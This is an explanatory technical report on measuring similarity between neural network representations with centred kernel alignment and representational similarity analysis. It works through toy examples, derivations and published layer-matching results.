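# Comparing neural network representations with CKA and RSA on shared inputs

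## What is compared, and why neurons cannot be matched directly

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similar two neural networks are internally. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, records the activity each input produces, and works out which inputs produce similar activity within each network. The score measures how well these two patterns of similarity agree. RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brains with each other and with computer models. Machine learning researchers more often use CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) adapted from earlier work on kernel methods.

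CKA and RSA compare networks' internal activity rather than their outputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can produce similar outputs when their internal activity differs, and different outputs when their internal activity seems similar.

### From a layer to a matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. Each position in the output list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation for the current input. When the network is given a picture of a cat, a layer with 500 neurons produces 500 activations.

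Recording a layer's activations for n inputs gives an activation matrix X with n rows and one column per neuron. Row i holds the activations of the whole layer for input i. Column j holds the activations of neuron j across all the inputs, which neuroscientists call the neuron's tuning. In this report, "representation" means this matrix of activations for one chosen layer and one chosen set of inputs. An input can be an image, a sentence or a single token (a word or piece of a word) within a sentence. The set of inputs is called the probe set, and it need not come from either network's training data.

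Take four pictures, of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, and two networks A and B whose chosen layers have two neurons each. These are toy numbers:

| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| dog | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| car | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| truck | 0 | 3 | −2.4 | 1.8 |

The two columns for A form the matrix X, and the two columns for B form the matrix Y. In network A, neuron 1 separates animals from vehicles, and neuron 2 separates the larger animal and vehicle from the smaller ones. Each neuron in network B mixes the two distinctions.

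### The neuron-matching problem

Comparing X with Y column by column, for example by correlating neuron 5 in one network with neuron 5 in the other, is unreliable because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each feed-forward layer computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the rows of $W_1$ and $b_1$, and the columns of $W_2$ to match, leaves the output the same for every input. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists this permutation among several changes to a transformer's weights that preserve its function. There is therefore no reason to expect neurons at the same position to do the same job in two networks trained from different random weights (different "seeds"). If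 the layers differ in width, some neurons cannot be matched one-to-one.

Reordering alone would be manageable, but parts of a transformer also have no preferred axes, so a whole layer's activity can rotate without affecting the output. This happens in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds its result to and later layers take as input. Many transformers normalise this vector with RMSNorm, which rescales it according to its length. Rotation does not change length, so rotating before or after the normalisation gives the same result, once RMSNorm's learned scale factors have been moved into neighbouring weights. *ARO* (2026) explains that if you rotate the stream and adjust every weight matrix that takes it as input or adds to it, the model still computes the same function. Theus and colleagues show that models with the older LayerNorm operation have the same freedom after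 their weights are rewritten.

In network B, for example, neuron 1 is 0.6 times A's neuron 1 minus 0.8 times A's neuron 2, and neuron 2 is 0.8 times A's neuron 1 plus 0.6 times A's neuron 2. This is a rotation, so no information is lost. But across the four pictures, A's size neuron has correlations of −0.55 and 0.35 with B's two neurons, so neither is a good match.

There is some evidence that real networks differ in this way. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually gives a bad network. But after aligning the permutations and rotations, Theus and colleagues found straight paths between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between vision transformers, along which the error rose little or not at all. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its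 evidence extends only to Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and the rotation aligns the activations but not the weights. The problem can also arise within a single network because, according to work reviewed in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), the axes of the residual stream move with depth.

Neurons inside the feed-forward layers are better candidates for matching, because φ acts on each neuron separately and so ties the activity to particular axes. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text. As a baseline, they repeated this after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, roughly a random rotation. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation beat the baseline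 by more than 0.5 on average. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, about 1.3 per cent. In GPT2-small, 4.16 per cent did. The conditions favoured matching, since the models shared an architecture and training data.

Individual neurons can still be meaningful, and some have counterparts in other networks. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that the share of these "universal" neurons in GPT-2 Small grew from 4.74 to 5.71 per cent between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. Switching them off disturbed the model's predictions far more than switching off other neurons, especially in the first layer. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a score based on the best possible matching of neurons, which splits a neuron between several partners when the networks' widths differ. They found that tuning carries over between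 networks at above-chance levels even in deep layers. But the counterparts are too few and too imperfect for comparing whole layers, and a score that requires them will report a difference between A and B where only the axes have changed.

### Comparing relations between inputs

We can compare how each network arranges the inputs instead of comparing individual neurons. In both networks, the cat lies at distance 2 from the dog, 4 from the car and about 4.47 from the truck. The other three pairwise distances also match, although no column of X looks like a column of Y.

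The algebra is short. Write the rotation as a matrix Q with $QQ^\top = I$, so that $Y = XQ$. The table of dot products between every pair of inputs in network B is

$$YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top,$$

which is network A's table. The rotation cancels. So does the width of the layer, since $XX^\top$ has n rows and n columns whether the layer has two neurons or ten thousand. Two networks of any size yield tables of the same shape, and a researcher can compare those entry by entry.

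Psychologists had this idea long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that a mental representation need not resemble the thing it represents. The representation of a square does not have to be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this match between relations among things and relations among their representations a second-order isomorphism. In 1998 Shimon Edelman based a theory of vision on it, in which the visual system must preserve the similarities among shapes but does not need copies of the shapes. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning back to the same idea.

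Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, applied the idea to artificial networks to settle a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that the content of a network's state is its position in the space of possible activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two such spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing, and that working out what the dimensions mean raises the original problem again. Laakso and Cottrell replied that two networks can be compared without knowing what their dimensions mean, even if they have different numbers of dimensions. One can compute the distances between activation patterns in each network and correlate the two lists of distances.

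Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted light measurements into five colours. Networks with between 3 and 10 hidden neurons had distance lists that correlated at 0.934 on average. The correlation between a network's hidden layer and its own inputs averaged only 0.232, so the input data did not account for the agreement between networks. Their results for networks with different input encodings are less convincing. Correlations were above 0.8 among three encodings that already resembled one another, but lower with a fourth, quite different encoding. In a second experiment, that lower correlation fell to about 0.3, which they attributed to shorter training.

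Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the matching problem, because a brain scanner records small blocks of tissue while a model consists of artificial neurons. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, gave the method its current name and form. The method reduces each brain region or model to a table of dissimilarities between stimuli, then compares the tables. A later review, *Representational geometry*, notes that fitting an explicit map from brain recordings to model neurons generally requires a separate set of experimental data, and that comparing tables avoids this requirement.

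The method requires matching each row of X to the row of Y for the same input, but not matching neurons between A and B. The cat–dog entries in the two tables are comparable only if "cat" and "dog" refer to the same inputs in both. Laakso and Cottrell explicitly assume that each activation pattern is labeled with the stimulus that produced it. Matching inputs is easy for two image models, since both can take the same pictures. For an image model and a language model, researchers must first decide that a picture and a caption count as the same input.

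### Three invariances

A score is invariant to a change if applying that change to either network does not affect the score. Choosing a score means choosing which differences between networks to ignore, and researchers mostly debate three kinds. In the formulas, s(X, Y) is the score.

**Orthogonal transformations** include rotations, reflections and reorderings of neurons. The measure s is invariant to them if s(XU, YV) = s(X, Y) for all matrices U and V with $U^\top U = I$ and $V^\top V = I$. Changing network A into network B is a two-neuron example, as is swapping A's two columns.

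**Isotropic scaling**, or uniform scaling, multiplies every activation in a network by the same positive number. A similarity measure s is invariant to it if s(αX, βY) = s(X, Y). Doubling all of A's activations moves the cat from (4, 1) to (8, 2). Every distance doubles, so the car is still twice as far from the cat as the dog is.

An **invertible linear transformation** is any linear mixing and stretching of neurons that another linear map can undo. A similarity measure s is invariant to these transformations if s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for all invertible matrices A and B. For example, dividing network A's neuron 1 by four and leaving neuron 2 unchanged is invertible, because multiplying neuron 1 by four undoes it, but the cat is now closer to the car than to the dog.

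| Change to network A | Cat to dog | Cat to car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | 4 |
| rotation into network B | 2 | 4 |
| all activations doubled | 4 | 8 |
| neuron 1 divided by four | 2 | 1 |

There is also an argument for ignoring the last change. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can absorb the inverse of any invertible linear map, so the network's output can stay the same. Maithra Raghu and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to defend invariance to all such maps.

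Kornblith and colleagues reject scores that disregard every invertible linear map of the activations. They prove that such a score cannot tell apart layers with at least as many neurons as inputs. Their other argument is based on how networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to the relative scale of different directions in activation space. Networks trained from different seeds also end up with similar principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A score that disregards scale gives the same result to two networks that agree only on these large directions and to two that agree only on tiny ones. A score that disregards both rotation and the separate scale of each neuron has the same problem, because combining rotations with separate rescalings yields every invertible linear map.

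Their case seems stronger when the aim is to compare which inputs a network places close together, because the score should then change if the cat moves from the dog's side to the car's. CKA in its usual forms, and RSA when it correlates Euclidean distances, are accordingly invariant to orthogonal transformation and isotropic scaling, but not to invertible linear maps in general. Sometimes a measure should not ignore even rotation. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", which a rotation would destroy.

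### What researchers use the scores for

Interpretability researchers use these scores to test whether networks trained from different seeds have similar representations, to find which layers correspond across architectures, and to see which layers changed during fine-tuning. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match layers between networks with different seeds and widths, which earlier scores had failed to do. They also found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. Other researchers have used such scores to track a network's representations during training, or to check how closely a small model's representations match those of the large model it was trained to imitate.

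## How CKA turns activations into a score

CKA takes the activation matrices X and Y and returns a number between 0 and 1. It computes a table of similarities between inputs for each network, centres both tables, adds up how well they agree, and divides by a term that removes the effect of scale.

The four pictures from the previous section will do as an example, with rounder numbers:

| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
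| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| car | −2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| truck | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Network A is the earlier network A with each neuron's mean subtracted and the sign of neuron 2 reversed, which leaves every distance between pictures the same. Network B is new, because the earlier B was a rotation of A and its CKA with A would be exactly 1. The new B has the same kinds of neuron as A, but animals and vehicles are further apart in it. The cat is 6 units from the car in B, compared with 4 in A.

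### Kernel matrices

A kernel is a function that takes the activations for two inputs and returns a measure of their similarity. The linear kernel is the dot product: multiply the two activations of each neuron, then add up the results. In network A, the cat and the dog have similarity 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives the kernel matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. With the pictures in the order cat, dog, car, truck, they are

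$$K=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}10&8&-8&-10\\8&10&-10&-8\\-8&-10&10&8\\-10&-8&8&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

CKA also works with other kernels, such as the RBF kernel, whose value decreases as the distance between two inputs grows. Most researchers use the linear kernel.

### Centring

Neurons often have mean activations far from zero, and dot products depend on those means. In the earlier version of network A, the cat was at (4, 1), the car at (0, 1) and the truck at (0, 3). The truck's dot product was 3 with both the cat and the car, although the truck was more than twice as far from the cat as from the car.

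Centring removes this dependence by replacing K with HKH, where H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. Multiplying by H on the left subtracts the mean of each column, and multiplying on the right subtracts the mean of each row, so every row and column of the result sums to zero. Subtracting each neuron's mean from X before computing K has the same effect. Centring the earlier A's kernel matrix gives the K shown above. The new A and B already have mean zero, so centring leaves K and L unchanged.

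Skipping centring can make the score badly wrong. Suppose we compare the earlier network A, which has non-zero means, to the new network A. The pictures have the same arrangement in both, so the score should be 1, but without centring the same formula gives 0.37.

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced the centred version in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012). They wanted to choose a good kernel for a learning algorithm by comparing its kernel matrix with one built from the correct labels. Cristianini and colleagues had proposed a score for this comparison in 2001, without centring. In a simple example where the uncentred score goes wrong, all the points of one class sit at one position and all the points of the other class at another, so a straight line separates the classes perfectly. With classes of equal size and a kernel that adds 1 to every dot product,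 the uncentred score is 0.707. The centred score is 1 whatever the class sizes. Cortes and colleagues also measured how each score correlated with the accuracy of various kernels on five real datasets. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.998 for the centred score. For the uncentred score, they were above 0.86 on four datasets but −0.45 on the fifth.

### HSIC

The third step measures the agreement between the two centred tables:

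$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because kernel matrices are symmetric, the trace here equals the sum of n² products, each of which multiplies an entry of the centred K by the entry in the same place in the centred L. The sum is large when pairs of inputs that are unusually similar in one network are also unusually similar in the other. In the example, each row contributes 5 × 10 + 3 × 8 + 3 × 8 + 5 × 10 = 148, so the four rows give 592. Dividing by (4 − 1)² = 9 gives an HSIC of 65.8.

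Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. For some kernels, a true HSIC of zero implies independence, but for the linear kernel it rules out only linear relationships.

The sum includes each input's similarity to itself, which inflates the result when n is small. A debiased version of HSIC corrects for this (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026, *Centered Kernel Distance*).

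### Normalisation

HSIC depends on scale. Doubling all of A's activations multiplies every entry of K by four, and so multiplies HSIC by four, although the arrangement of the pictures has not changed. CKA removes this effect by dividing by the geometric mean of each network's HSIC with itself:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)^{1/2}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)^{1/2}}.$$

The factor (n − 1)² cancels, so we can work with the traces alone. The sum of squared entries is 272 for K and 1,312 for L, and the score is

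$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{592}{\sqrt{272\times 1312}}=\frac{592}{597.4}=0.991.$$

If you write each centred table as one long list of n² numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it cannot exceed 1. Cortes and colleagues prove that, given valid kernels, it also cannot be negative, although cosines in general can be. The lowest possible score is therefore zero, and there is no value for "opposite" arrangements.

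### Comparing inputs and comparing neurons give the same number

So far the calculation has compared similarities between inputs. With the linear kernel, comparing neurons gives exactly the same result. Suppose that every neuron has mean zero. Since the trace of a product stays the same when its last factor moves to the front,

$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y)=\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2,$$

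where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Doing the same in the denominator gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is the dot product, across all the inputs, of one neuron in B with one neuron in A, which is their covariance up to a constant. In the example, the two animal–vehicle neurons have dot product 4 × (2 × 3) = 24, the two size neurons have dot product 4, and the mixed pairs have dot product 0. The squares of all the entries sum to 576 + 16 = 592, as before.

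CKA adds up the squared covariances of all pairs of neurons, one from A and one from B, so no one has to decide which neuron in B corresponds to which in A. A rotation changes the individual covariances but not the sum of their squares.

The two forms need different amounts of memory and computation. The kernel matrices have n² entries each, while $Y^\top X$ has one entry per pair of neurons. For 75,000 tokens and two layers of 512 neurons, each kernel matrix has over 5 billion entries and $Y^\top X$ has about 262,000. When the layers have far more neurons than there are inputs, the kernel form needs less memory and computation.

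Statisticians had this score decades before machine learning researchers adopted it. Escoufier defined it in the early 1970s as the "RV coefficient", and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses both that name and CKA for the same formula. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, describe its use in food science, where researchers compare tasters' descriptions of a set of wines or yogurts with chemical measurements of the same products. They remark that researchers working on kernel-based scores seem to have overlooked the RV coefficient despite the similarities.

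Josse and Holmes note that when each network has a single neuron, the CKA score is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a CKA of 0.25. They also note that if a researcher first rescales every neuron to have the same variance, the numerator becomes a sum of squared correlations instead of squared covariances, which can change the score. In the example, this rescaling makes A and B identical and raises the score from 0.991 to 1.

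### Directions with high variance dominate

CKA gives some kinds of agreement between two networks more weight than others. The weights depend on the principal components of each network's activity. Each component corresponds to a pattern across the n inputs, which is an eigenvector of the centred kernel matrix, and the eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along that component. Network A has two patterns, an animal–vehicle pattern (+, +, −, −) with eigenvalue 16 and a size pattern (+, −, +, −) with eigenvalue 4. Network B has the same two patterns with eigenvalues 36 and 4.

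Write $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, and $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ for those of L. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The squared term is 1 when two patterns are the same (up to sign) and 0 when they are unrelated. Its weight is the product of the two eigenvalues. In the example, the animal–vehicle pattern contributes 16 × 36 = 576 to the numerator and the size pattern contributes 4 × 4 = 16, so 97 per cent of the agreement comes from the animal–vehicle pattern.

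Two older scores use the same squared terms with different weights. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combination of A's neurons and the combination of B's neurons that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. Its score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Averaging the squares amounts to deleting both eigenvalues from the formula. The linear regression score is the share of variance in A's neurons that can be predicted from B's, which amounts to keeping only A's eigenvalues.

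The difference shows up when B shares just one pattern with A. Suppose that B's other neuron groups the cat with the truck and the dog with the car, a pattern that is absent from A, while B's eigenvalues stay at 36 and 4:

| Patterns that B shares with A | Linear CKA | Linear regression | CCA (squared) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | 0.991 | 1 | 1 |
| animal–vehicle only | 0.964 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
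| size only | 0.027 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Removing all information about size from B lowers CKA by less than 0.03, while removing the animal–vehicle distinction reduces it almost to zero. CCA gives the same score in both cases.

Cloos, Li and colleagues derived a general rule for this effect in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024). If you replace one principal component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance and compare the result with the original, CKA drops by roughly that component's squared eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. In network A, size accounts for 20 per cent of the variance, but replacing it with noise would lower the score by only about 6 per cent. The rule matched their measurements on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

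The effect can be extreme in real networks, which can have hundreds of components. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components before the change in CKA exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models with different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted a sentence's sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. So the small components held useful information but had almost no effect on the score.

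Removing the largest components instead lowers CKA sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data with a few large components and a long tail of small ones. Removing the largest component took CKA from 1 to 0.273, and removing the largest five took it to 0.043.

Weighting by variance has some justification, because networks trained from different seeds agree mainly on their largest components. In Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, the part that two networks shared in the last layer before the output had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A score that weighted every component equally would mostly measure the parts that differ from seed to seed. But Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether some other weighting would be better, and the BERT result seems like a good reason to look for one.

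### The theorem against CCA

CCA ignores variance altogether, which causes a different problem. It gives the same score after any invertible linear map of the neurons, so Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about wide layers applies to it. In that theorem, let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows and p columns, and let s be a score for which s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) for every Z and every invertible matrix M. If X and Y both have rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

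Rank n means that no row is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. A wide layer normally meets this condition unless its activations have some exact redundancy.

To prove this, we add p − n rows to the bottom of X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same for Y to make Y′. Let $M = X'^{-1}Y'$. This matrix is invertible and X′M = Y′. The top n rows of that equation are XM = Y. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z).

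With four pictures, a linear map can turn any layer of four neurons into any other, as long as both have rank 4. One layer could come from a trained network that groups the animals together, and the other could contain random numbers. A score that is unaffected by such maps can't distinguish the two layers. (CCA subtracts each neuron's mean first, which lowers the threshold from n neurons to n − 1 for n pictures.) CKA can still distinguish them by the distances between the pictures' activations in each layer.

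This mattered for CCA because people often wanted to compare convolutional image classifiers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it produces one activation per filter per position. Some of these layers have more neurons than the training set has images, so a researcher would need more images than the network was trained on for CCA to give a meaningful score.

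Two variants of CCA already took some account of variance. SVCCA discards the smallest principal components before running CCA, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the combinations that account for more of a layer's activity. The theorem does not apply directly to either, since neither is invariant to every invertible linear map. It also does not apply when inputs far outnumber neurons, as they do when a researcher records a language model's activations on tens of thousands of tokens.

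### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a practical test that uses two networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. For each layer in one network, the layer with the highest similarity score in the other should be the one at the same depth.

In 2019 they ran this test on 10 small convolutional networks that sorted the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. The networks had 10 layers, and the test left out the output layer. They also ran it on 10 Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, and they recorded activations at four different points within a sublayer. The table shows how often each score found the right layer, with the lowest and highest results across the four points for the Transformers:

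| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCA (squared) | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| SVCCA (squared) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

On the convolutional networks, CKA almost always found the right layer. Guessing among nine layers would be right 11 per cent of the time, so the CCA variants did little or no better than chance. The main scores also rank by how many of the two networks' eigenvalues they use as weights. CCA uses neither network's, regression uses one network's, and CKA uses both. Normalisation was just as important, because linear HSIC without the final division found the right layer only 22.2 per cent of the time.

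The result mattered at the time because earlier work had suggested that networks with different seeds have little in common internally. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reported that, for most convolutional layers, very few neurons in one network had a matching group in another. CKA showed that these layers could still arrange images in similar ways.

The theorem probably doesn't fully explain CCA's failure. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, while the widest layer in these networks has 16 filters at 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 neurons. That is below the theorem's threshold, although CCA can find spurious correlations well before a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs.

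The Transformer results are much less one-sided. Most of the scores did reasonably well, and all beat the 8 per cent expected from guessing. CCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four recording points. CKA's clearest advantage was at the fourth, just after an operation that rescales each neuron separately. That rescaling doesn't affect CCA, which is invariant to all invertible linear maps.

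Besides matching layers, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to study a convolutional network that they had made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. The deeper network was less accurate. According to CKA, more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they contributed little. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as the CKA scores had implied.

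CKA's results have been more mixed in later versions of the layer-matching test. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained 10 ResNet-18 convolutional networks and 10 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Linear CKA identified the right layer 96.1 per cent of the time in ResNet-18 but only 34.8 per cent in the transformer. Projection-weighted CCA scored 12.5 and 8.3 per cent, the same as guessing among ResNet-18's eight blocks and the transformer's twelve.

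For language models, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) ran the test on five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. Linear CKA was right 69 per cent of the time for the small models and 61 per cent for the medium ones, compared with 50 and 44 per cent for SVCCA and 16 and 7 per cent for linear regression. Their own method was right 88 and 89 per cent of the time. It builds a small dictionary of example tokens for each layer, chosen so that their activations can reconstruct those of other tokens, and measures how many examples two dictionaries share. Researchers still compare new scores with linear CKA in this test, as in *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026).

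A high CKA score between two layers is weak evidence that they correspond if other layers score just as highly. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compared every layer of two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters. From about layer 4 to layer 22, nearly every pair of layers had a CKA close to 1, so CKA could not identify which layers corresponded between the models. A few high-variance directions that persist through many layers would produce this pattern, though the comparison did not test that explanation.

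## How RSA compares distance matrices, and when it equals CKA

RSA compares tables of distances between inputs, called representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs), whereas CKA compares tables of similarities. A researcher using RSA chooses how to measure the distance between two inputs and how to compare two RDMs. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, therefore defines RSA as a family of scores. One of these scores equals the CKA score when a centring step is added.

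### Choosing a distance

The simplest choice is the Euclidean distance or its square. In the last section's network A, the cat is at (2, 1) and the car at (−2, 1), so their squared distance is 4² + 0² = 16. With the pictures in the order cat, dog, car, truck, the RDMs of squared distances for A and B are

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&16&20\\4&0&20&16\\16&20&0&4\\20&16&4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad E=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&36&40\\4&0&40&36\\36&40&0&4\\40&36&4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

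Squared distances add up across perpendicular directions, so it is easy to work out how much each part of a representation contributes to the total. The squared distance between the cat and the truck is 20, of which 16 comes from the animal–vehicle neuron and 4 from the size neuron.

Early RSA studies mostly used the correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two inputs' activations across neurons. This distance ignores each input's average activation and how strongly the activations vary around that average. One reason to ignore the average in brain scans is that each small block of tissue pools many neurons, which exaggerates activity that all the neurons share. But van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, warn that the correlation distance can be large for two inputs that barely activate the recorded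 brain region. Their patterns are then mostly noise, so r is near 0 and the distance is near 1, even though the recordings can't be used to distinguish the two inputs.

The correlation distance also depends on the choice of axes, which is a serious drawback for comparing neural networks. In network A, it is 0 between the cat and the dog and 2 between the cat and the car. Rotating A by 45 degrees gives new neurons that are the difference and the sum of the old ones, divided by √2. The cat moves to about (0.7, 2.1), the dog to (2.1, 0.7) and the car to (−2.1, −0.7). The correlation distance is now 2 between the cat and the dog and 0 between the cat and the car. The RDMs from before and after the rotation have a correlation of −0.5, even though the Euclidean distances haven't changed. The example is extreme because it has only two neurons, but the correlation distance is not invariant to rotation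 in wider layers either.

Noise in brain recordings also inflates distances. Even if two stimuli produce identical activity, the measured patterns differ a little, so the estimated distance is above zero. Cross-validated distances remove this bias by using repeated measurements. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the measured differences between the cat's and the dog's activity in two separate scanning runs. The ordinary estimate is the squared length of their average, which includes squared noise. The cross-validated estimate is $\delta_1\delta_2^\top$, in which the noise cancels on average because it is independent between runs. Some of these estimates are negative, and researchers have to keep them to avoid bringing the bias back.

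Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated how correlated noise can bias a comparison between models. They generated pure noise for four conditions measured in sequence, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbours. They then compared how well two models fitted, one that grouped conditions 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, and one that grouped 1 and 3 against 2 and 4. Ordinary distances favoured the first model in about 77 per cent of simulations, because neighbours in the sequence looked similar. Cross-validated distances favoured each model half the time. Cross-validation increases the variance of the distances, however, and with only two runs it doubles the part that comes from noise alone. An artificial network normally produces the same activations every time it receives the same input, so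 its distances don't need cross-validation.

### Dropping the diagonal

An RDM is symmetric, and its diagonal is zero because each input is at distance zero from itself. Researchers therefore compare only the n(n − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal. For the four pictures, these are (4, 16, 20, 20, 16, 4) in A and (4, 36, 40, 40, 36, 4) in B.

Including the diagonal can produce a high correlation between unrelated RDMs. For example, two unrelated RDMs for 20 inputs each contain 190 pairwise distances, and the correlation between these two lists should be about zero. If the distances in each list have a standard deviation of one fifth of their mean, adding the 20 diagonal zeros to both lists raises the correlation to about 0.7. The zeros are far below every other value and are in the same positions in both lists, so the correlation mostly reflects that each input is closer to itself than to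 any other input.

*Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) showed this with a simulation and suggested that a published result about how the brain sorts objects into categories might depend on it. The paper still recommends estimating the diagonal from repeated measurements, because the difference between two measurements of the same stimulus shows how reliable the RDM is, but those values shouldn't be included in the comparison.

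### Comparing the two lists

The usual ways of comparing the lists keep different amounts of information:

| Comparison | What it ignores | Score for A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | overall scale | 0.995 |
| Pearson correlation | scale, and any constant added to every distance | 0.990 |
| Spearman correlation | everything except the order of the distances | 1 |
| Whitened cosine | overall scale | 0.991 |

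Pearson correlation is unaffected by adding the same constant to every squared distance. This helps when noise added the constant, but it can also hide a real difference. If we add 100 to each of A's squared distances, the cat's squared distance is 104 to the dog and 120 to the truck, so the four pictures are almost equally far apart. The Pearson correlation with the original A is still 1, while the cosine falls to 0.92. In simulations by Diedrichsen and colleagues, Pearson correlation did no better than chance at distinguishing two models that differed only in the ratio of within-category to between-category distances.

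Spearman correlation suits theories that predict only an ordering, such as that animals are closer to each other than to vehicles. It gives A and B a perfect score because the pictures' distances have the same order in both. Standard Spearman correlation favours models that predict many equal distances, so van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a variant that breaks ties at random and averages the results.

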